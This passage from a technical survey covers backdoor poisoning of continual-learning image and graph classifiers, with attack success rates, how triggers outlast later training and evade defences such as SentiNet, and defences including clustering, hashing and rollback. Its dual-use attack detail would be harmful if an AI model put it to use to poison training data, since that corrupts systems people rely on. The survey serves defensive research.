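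Real networks have many interacting weights, and their losses aren't exactly quadratic. Still, the model fits the result in *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* that a backdoor survived nine clean tasks under EWC on permuted MNIST. It is less informative about class-incremental learning, where weight penalties alone hardly work.

### Backdoors in prompt-based learners

The stronger exemplar-free learners, which store no old images, start from a large pretrained network. Nguyen and colleagues attacked six that keep a pretrained vision transformer and learn prompts, which are small sets of numbers fed into it along with the image. L2P, the first of these methods, has a pool of prompts, each with a key. For every image, it picks the prompts whose keys best match the image's features.

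Nguyen and colleagues assume an attacker who supplies the images for one class and can't see the learner or anyone else's data. The attacker alters at most 25 images and leaves their labels correct. To make the trigger work on a network that keeps changing, the attacker trains a stand-in learner on another image collection and continues to update it while adjusting the trigger. The table gives success rates in per cent after the last task on ImageNet-R, averaged over three runs, when the poisoned class belongs to the first task.

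| Learner | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 99.76 | 99.56 | 98.24 |
| DualPrompt | 99.57 | 99.26 | 96.17 |
| CODA-Prompt | 98.16 | 96.55 | 71.27 |
| HiDe-Prompt | 98.65 | 94.66 | 93.79 |
| L2P-PGP | 99.33 | 99.36 | 98.84 |
| DualPrompt-PGP | 99.83 | 99.17 | 97.01 |

These are averages over images of every class the learner has seen, including classes that arrived after the poison. Accuracy on clean images changed by at most about one percentage point. The attack relied on a trigger three times as strong at test time as in the poisoned training images, which would make it easier to notice.

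The way these learners choose prompts helps explain why the backdoor lasts. In DualPrompt-PGP, triggered images matched one prompt best, and ordinary images matched that prompt least. The learner would therefore seldom select it for later clean images, so training on them would leave it mostly unchanged. CODA-Prompt mixes all its prompts for every image, so the clean prompts still influence the answer. Nguyen and colleagues think this is why the attack did worst against CODA-Prompt.

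Persistence again depended on the attack's design. On photographs of birds, the new attack succeeded more than 99.9% of the time against four of these learners, while an earlier attack that also leaves labels correct succeeded between 10% and 58% of the time. Not having a memory therefore gives a learner some protection against an attacker who doesn't plan for later training, but little against one who does.

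A high success rate doesn't prove that the learner has a backdoor, because a trigger designed on a stand-in network may turn into an adversarial pattern that fools any similar network, poisoned or not. Nguyen and colleagues checked this by showing triggered images to learners trained only on clean data. When they designed the trigger with the usual loss function, the clean learners gave the attacker's label between 34% and 97% of the time. When they used a loss that raises the target class's score without also lowering the other classes' scores, the rate dropped to zero in all four tests, so the success rates in the table come from the poisoned images.

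PBTO needs the same check because it also designs its trigger on a stand-in, and because adversarial patterns can also survive model updates. Liu and colleagues designed some to keep working as a class-incremental learner's number of classes grew ninefold, and these patterns beat earlier methods by an average of 31.28%.

An attacker can also poison the pretrained network that the learner starts from. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues designed such a backdoor for class-incremental learners in *Incremental Learning, Incremental Backdoor Threats*, assuming that the attacker knows nothing about the classes the victim will add. Earlier attacks on pretrained models are less effective without that knowledge. A learner that freezes its feature extractor would be especially vulnerable to a working backdoor of this kind, because later training could not change how the extractor responds to the trigger.

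Attackers who only want to do damage don't need a trigger. The single-task poisoning that Pawlak and colleagues tested increased forgetting and also made exemplar-free learners worse at learning new tasks.

### What disappears with the memory

A learner that stores no examples can still have a backdoor in its weights or prompts, and distillation can copy that backdoor from one network to the next. But the learner can't replay a triggered image or average one into a prototype, and an attacker has no exemplar files to rewrite.

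Deleting a memory after an attack only stops replay from renewing the backdoor, because the network has already trained on the poison. Even an ordinary backdoor may then take several tasks to fade. Deletion also removes the clean exemplars, so iCaRL would lose its prototypes.

Some exemplar-free learners keep a summary of the old data that lasts longer than an exemplar would. In SimpleCIL, any poisoned images in a class permanently shift its stored average, because the learner has no old images from which to recompute it. A small set of exemplars may happen to contain no poisoned images. Anyone who suspects poisoning can also inspect the exemplars, whereas the average doesn't reveal which images went into it.

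## Checking, cleaning and replacing the memory

A defender can act before the learner picks its exemplars, while they are in storage, when the learner uses them, or after the network has learned from them. Screening new data works against an attacker who supplies images or labels, and protecting the stored files works against one who can write to the memory. Limiting the influence of single exemplars helps against both, provided most exemplars are clean. None of these measures stops an attacker who has changed the weights or the training code, so in that case the defender can only repair the model.

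### Finding a cluster of poisoned images

Activation clustering screens for poisoned examples using the network's activations instead of the pixels. The network may classify both a dog image containing a trigger and an ordinary cat image as "cat", but it relies on different features in each, so their activations tend to differ.

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners*, Zhong and colleagues apply the method after each task. They sort the training images by predicted class, take each image's activations from the second-to-last hidden layer and compress them to two numbers. They then split each class into two groups with k-means, which assigns every image to the nearer of two centres. The silhouette score measures how clean the split is. For one image it is

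$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is the image's average distance to its own group and $b$ its average distance to the other group. A class is suspicious if its average score is high and one group is about as large as the expected number of poisoned images.

They tested this on deep generative replay in the domain-incremental scenario. They poisoned 3,000 of the 60,000 images (5%) in the last of ten tasks and labelled them all "0". As expected, class 0 had the highest silhouette score. The method flagged 3,021 images in that class as suspicious, of which 2,896 were poisoned. It found 96.5% of the poisoned images (recall), and 95.9% of the images it flagged were poisoned (precision). The average of the flagged images reproduced the checkerboard trigger.

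The method missed 104 poisoned images, or about 0.17% of the task. That could be enough to keep the backdoor working, since poisoning 0.1% of a task still did clear damage in the same study. But Zhong and colleagues also correct the labels of the flagged images and train on them again, which counteracts the missed images. In the 0.1% test, every triggered image had the attacker's label. After the correction, fewer than 4% of the triggered images of other digits still have it, so a network that can't distinguish the missed images from the corrected ones should give the attacker's label a probability of only about 4%. Zhong and colleagues don't report how often the trigger worked after this retraining.

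The conditions also favoured the defender. About a third of the images labelled "0" were poisoned, which makes a large, obvious cluster, and the size check used the true poisoning rate, which a real defender wouldn't know. If an attacker poisons every image of a class, there is no clean group to compare with. Pawlak and colleagues make the same objection to most standard defences, which assume that only a small share of the data is bad.

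### Screening 500 images or 20 exemplars

The best time to screen a class is when it arrives, because the learner then has all of its images. Suppose 25 of the 500 images labelled "cat" are poisoned, and a test flags 90% of poisoned images and 5% of clean ones. In a clean class of the same size, the test would flag 25 images on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. In the poisoned class it flags about 46, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

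If the learner has kept 20 images and one of them is poisoned, the test flags 1.85 images on average, compared with 1 on a clean list. Since 64% of clean lists have at least one flagged image and 26% have at least two, the number of flagged images is almost useless for telling whether a list contains a poisoned one.

The defender could still discard every flagged exemplar and lose only 5% of the clean ones, but the test would probably be less accurate on so few images. Activation clustering relies on many poisoned images lying close together. A single poisoned image is hard to tell from a clean image of an unusual cat, and herding may have picked other unusual cats to balance the list. Averaging doesn't help either, because it needs several poisoned images. Averaging 25 images with the same fixed trigger would shrink the differences between them to about a fifth and leave the trigger at full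 strength.

Early screening also corrects the class average that herding tries to match. In the earlier idealised example, herding placed the first poisoned image 11th. If screening leaves three poisoned images among about 450 clean ones, the first would come 76th, so a list of 20 would contain no poisoned images.

People can also check the exemplars. *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* uses a trigger too faint to see because an audit could easily find a visible one. However, the attack also gives its images false labels, and a person would notice a dog labelled "cat" even without seeing the trigger. At five seconds each, checking the labels of 2,000 exemplars takes less than three hours. This check would miss attacks that leave the labels correct, such as the one by Nguyen and colleagues on prompt-based learners.

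### Accidental errors and deliberate ones

Most methods for keeping a replay memory clean deal with accidental labelling errors. Kim and colleagues combine their filter with self-supervised training, which learns features without labels, so wrong labels can't distort them. Bang and colleagues accept some wrong labels in exchange for variety and deal with them later. Before each pass through the memory, their method divides it into three parts. It trains normally on images whose labels look right. When a label looks wrong, the method relabels the image if the network is confident of another label, and otherwise uses the image without a label.

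Newer methods often wait before adding samples to the replay memory. In *Reinforced Interactive Continual Learning via Real-time Noisy Human Feedback* (2025), new samples first enter a delay buffer. A separate model computes a margin, which is the score for the given label minus the highest score for any other label. This margin tends to rise for correct labels and stay low or negative for wrong ones. A sample moves into the replay memory only if two such checks agree, and the learner keeps samples judged clean in a separate memory from those judged noisy.

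The model that does the checking must learn from noisy labels, so it uses generalised cross-entropy, $(1-p_y^q)/q$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the given label and $q$ lies between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss with respect to the label's logit has magnitude $p_y^q(1-p_y)$, compared with $1-p_y$ for ordinary cross-entropy. If $p_y=0.01$ and $q=0.7$, the magnitude is about 0.04 instead of 0.99, so a label to which the model assigns a low probability has little effect on training.

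*SEED* (2026), a malware detection method, waits one, three or eleven months before storing a sample, on the assumption that its label will be more accurate by then. *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning* (2026) uses evidence from neighbouring samples to decide what to replay, because a rising loss on a stored image may mean either that the network is forgetting something it learned correctly or that the label is wrong. This improved three replay methods on two datasets when label noise was moderate or high, but with cleaner labels the benefit depended on the replay method.

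These results don't carry over to backdoors. The neighbour experiments used symmetric noise, in which each wrong label was equally likely, whereas a backdoor attacker gives the same wrong label to images with the same mark. Suppose an image of a cow labelled "horse" scores 2 for horse and 5 for cow. Its margin is −3, so the check rejects it. Once the network has learned the trigger, an image of a dog with the trigger and the label "cat" may score 6 for cat and 3 for dog. Its margin of 3 looks like that of a clean image. Its neighbours may be other dogs with the same trigger and label, so comparing it with them may not reveal the error. Waiting a few months doesn't help unless someone checks the label again.

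Fewer methods deal with deliberate attacks. Lin and colleagues designed a backdoor defense that identifies poisoned samples within each task and selectively recovers them, so it can act while the whole task is still available. Umer and Polikar's adversary-aware continual learning trains the network to respond to a conspicuous pattern that the defender chooses. This pattern is meant to overpower the attacker's fainter one.

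### Hashes and records of origin

Integrity hashes can detect changes that an attacker makes to the memory after screening, which the screening itself would miss. A hash is a short number computed from a file, such as the 256-bit output of SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to produce a different file with the same hash. The learner computes a hash when it stores an exemplar and again before each replay. If the two differ, the file has changed.

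The hash has to cover the label as well as the image. In iCaRL it should also cover the exemplar's position on the list, because an attacker could otherwise move a poisoned image to first place, where it would be kept longest. The original hashes must be stored where the attacker can't write, or the attacker could replace them too. Hashes for 2,000 exemplars take up only 64 kB, about 1% of the space of the CIFAR images.

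A hash can confirm that an exemplar hasn't changed since the learner stored it, but not that it was clean to begin with. Ariffin and colleagues mention two ways an attacker might corrupt a memory's labels: breaking into the store, or compromising the labelling process that feeds it. Hashes would expose the break-in. If the labelling process is compromised, the learner computes the hash from the wrong label, and every later check succeeds. The same happens with a triggered image from a dishonest supplier. Hashes also don't stop an insider who leaves the files alone and controls only which ones the learner replays.

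A provenance record lists who supplied each image, who labelled it and when. Once someone finds a poisoned exemplar, the record shows which others came from the same source and which tasks they were in, though it doesn't detect poison itself. It should include images that the learner has discarded, since the network also trained on those.

*Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes two ways to defeat a backdoor: keep the trigger from activating, or keep the network from learning the false label. Knowing who supplied each example can help with the false label if several contributors supply the same class, because the defender can compare their labels. The learner can also limit each contributor to, say, two of a class's 20 exemplars. Neither measure helps when one contributor supplies the whole class.

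### Limiting the effect of one exemplar

A median is less sensitive to bad exemplars than the average that iCaRL uses as its prototype. The table uses the earlier example of dogs at 10 stored as cats. It gives the typical position of the cat prototype for a list of 20 exemplars, assuming that the clean cats vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

| Poisoned exemplars | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
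| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 11 | 5.5 | 10 |

Seven poisoned exemplars move the boundary with the dogs from 5 to about 5.4 with the median, and to 6.75 with the mean. The median fails completely once more than half of the list is poisoned.

The median also has drawbacks when there is no attack. For normally distributed features, the median of 20 exemplars is about as accurate as the mean of 13. With many features, the simplest version takes the median of each one separately, which can discard useful information. If a feature for visible whiskers is 1 in 40% of cat pictures and 0 in the rest, its mean is 0.4 but its median is 0. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the exemplars, uses all the features together and avoids some of this loss.

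A robust prototype doesn't protect the feature extractor, so it can't stop a trigger that gives dog images the features of ordinary cats. With plain replay, which doesn't use prototypes, the defender has to limit how much each exemplar affects training.

*Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* (2026) proposes checking the memory for outliers and for samples with unusually large influence, and replaying exemplars less often if they are old or have low trust scores. Reducing replay with age weakens clean exemplars as much as poisoned ones. If each task halves an exemplar's weight, nine rounds of replay have about the same total effect as two rounds at full weight. Trust scores avoid this problem only if they can distinguish poisoned exemplars from clean ones.

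### Why deletion does not repair the network

Deleting a poisoned exemplar stops future replay but leaves what the network has already learned from it. The learner can't simply subtract the exemplar's changes to the weights, because those changes affected every later update. *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* warns that methods which try to reverse the contribution of suspect samples may need partial retraining. *ErrorEraser* (2025) tries to erase what a network has learned from wrong labels by adjusting its decisions around representative noisy samples, but it doesn't address triggers.

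Replaying clean exemplars does little against a backdoor, because they don't contain the trigger. A more direct remedy is to add the trigger to clean pictures of dogs and train on them with the label "dog". If the trigger shifts the features by $\delta$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, each such picture $x$ changes the backdoor's strength, $w_{\text{cat}}^\top\delta$, by

$$-\eta\,p_{\text{cat}}\left(\varphi(x)^\top\delta+\|\delta\|^2\right).$$

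This usually weakens the backdoor, and does so fastest when the network still assigns high probability to the attacker's label. The defender needs to know the trigger to do this, and activation clustering may reveal it.

Even then, the repair may be incomplete. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue that many different patterns can activate the same backdoor. They estimated the direction in which a trigger moves an image's features by subtracting the average features of clean images from those of triggered ones. They then searched for small changes to each image that would move its features in that direction and produce the attacker's label.

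They tested networks that standard repairs had apparently fixed. On CIFAR-10, a repair called BAN reduced the original trigger's success rate to between 8% and 21%, but the new patterns succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. After another repair, NAD, the original trigger succeeded 7% to 10% of the time and the new patterns 63% to 85%. Training on triggered images with correct labels, as in the repair that Zhong and colleagues use, also reduced the success rates of most original triggers to near chance but often left the new patterns effective. In terms of the formula, the repair may stop one pattern from producing $\delta$ without removing the response to $\delta$ from the output weights.

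It is uncertain how much of this weakness is left over from the backdoor. The new patterns could change each pixel by up to an eighth of its range, and adversarial changes of that size often fool clean networks too. Abad and colleagues show that clean networks ignore the original trigger, but their main results don't include the same check for the new patterns. The networks also learned all their classes at once, so the experiments don't show how later tasks would affect the remaining weakness.

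### Defences against backdoors built to last

Guo and colleagues tested two defences against their latent attack, in which the attacker controls the training of one task. SentiNet finds the part of an image that most affects the network's prediction and pastes it onto other images. If those images all get the same label, that part is probably a trigger. I-BAU repairs the network by repeatedly finding the small image changes that do the most damage and training the network to resist them.

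With a learner that uses Learning without Forgetting, SentiNet reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 89.5% and the learner's accuracy from 83% to 81%. I-BAU reduced them to 88% and 79%. But the attackers had prepared for both defences by training the network to hide its attention to the trigger from SentiNet and to resist the kind of artificial trigger that a defender might reconstruct. Guo and colleagues didn't report how well the defences worked without this preparation. They also didn't test activation clustering, and the learner had no exemplar memory to clean.

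*BadGCL* shows more clearly how much preparation matters, though on graph data. Its attacker controls the first task and normally keeps the number of connections in the trigger close to a chosen level. The table gives percentages for PDGNNs, a replay learner, in the class-incremental test on CoraFull. The last two columns are for an attack that doesn't control the trigger's structure. AACL is adversary-aware continual learning, and the other four are defences for graph networks.

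| Defence | Accuracy, full attack | Success, full attack | Accuracy, structure uncontrolled | Success, structure uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.93 | 98.74 | 78.12 | 98.52 |
| AGNNCert | 77.81 | 98.46 | 77.86 | 98.34 |
| AACL | 74.62 | 96.34 | 72.31 | 93.46 |
| OD | 76.58 | 95.57 | 75.42 | 90.64 |
| RIGBD | 75.24 | 94.15 | 73.56 | 69.82 |
| A²GBD | 68.86 | 89.42 | 65.22 | 83.36 |

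Against the full attack, A²GBD lowers the model's accuracy and the attack's success rate by roughly nine points each. RIGBD works much better when the attacker hasn't controlled the trigger's structure, lowering the success rate by almost 29 points. AGNNCert has little effect in either case, because it only changes how the trained network combines information and leaves the backdoor in the weights.

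Another experiment in the same paper suggests that retraining on old data can undo a repair. When the model was trained on the first task again in place of the fifth, tenth or fifteenth, the backdoor became more successful each time. The paper calls these repeats "benign" but also describes the repeated task as poisoned, so it's unclear whether the repeated data included the triggered items. If it did, the model was simply trained on the poison again; otherwise, clean data alone strengthened the backdoor, as in the language-model tests by Cui and colleagues.

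### Going back to an earlier network

A more thorough repair is to restore the weights from before the attack. Pawlak and colleagues save a copy of the network before each task and test for poisoning after training. If they find any, they restore the copy and skip the task. To test for poisoning, they compare the network's average activations before and after training and measure how quickly the differences add up from layer to layer. They treat a task as poisoned if the differences add up faster than in a known clean task.

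With the best of five thresholds, the test detected 85% of tasks in which every image was corrupted and 70% of tasks in which half of the classes were corrupted. It wrongly flagged about 2% of clean tasks. The paper reports that 8% of the test tasks were poisoned, but its percentages fit 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones. If only 8% were poisoned, about a quarter of the flagged tasks would be clean. A backdoor in 5% of a task's images would probably be harder to detect, because it changes far fewer images.

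Checking accuracy on held-out images is not a good substitute, because the learner has to take those images from the same delivery, so they are corrupted too. In the experiments, accuracy on them looked reasonable.

Restoring a copy of the network from before the poisoned task removes everything it learned from that task, as long as the learner also deletes the task's exemplars. But the network also loses the task's new classes, so an attacker can still keep the learner from acquiring them. The loss is greater if the poison is found late. For example, if someone finds poison from the first task after the tenth, restoring the old copy erases all ten tasks, and most of the data needed to relearn them is gone.

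A clean memory can limit the damage. Pawlak and colleagues mainly tested learners without exemplars, but in a supplementary test they added a memory of 2,000 images. The table gives final accuracy in per cent when they blurred every image of one of the two classes in the third CIFAR-10 task.

| Learner | Earlier tasks, clean | Earlier tasks, attacked | Later tasks, clean | Later tasks, attacked |
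|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without Forgetting, no exemplars | 62.3 | 43.8 | 63.9 | 50.2 |
| Plain replay, 2,000 exemplars | 73.9 | 73.8 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

The memory protected the other tasks but not the poisoned one. When Pawlak and colleagues blurred both classes in that task, the replay learner's final accuracy on clear images of those classes fell from 74.8% to zero, while the learner without exemplars still reached 39.9%. The clear exemplars probably made blur the easiest way to recognise the new classes, so the network assigned clear images to the old ones. The researchers consider it unrealistic that their set-up guarantees a clean memory when the attack begins.

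### Training again from clean exemplars

The most reliable repair is to remove the poisoned exemplars, discard the network and train a new one from random weights. This erases everything the old weights contained, but any poisoned exemplars left in the memory can create the backdoor again.

The supplementary test by Pawlak and colleagues gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost by training a fresh network on the memory alone, because it includes GDumb, a learner that always does this. Without an attack, GDumb reached 66.9% on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 exemplars, compared with 79.1% for plain replay. On CIFAR-100, where the same memory has to cover ten times as many classes, GDumb reached 20.4% and plain replay 47.4%.

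Most of that loss comes from having so few images. With 400 exemplars per class and all the images of the newest task, the fresh network was three points more accurate than replay in Cho and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests. A learner with that much storage could replace a poisoned network while losing little besides computing time, provided it can find the poison among its 40,000 exemplars.
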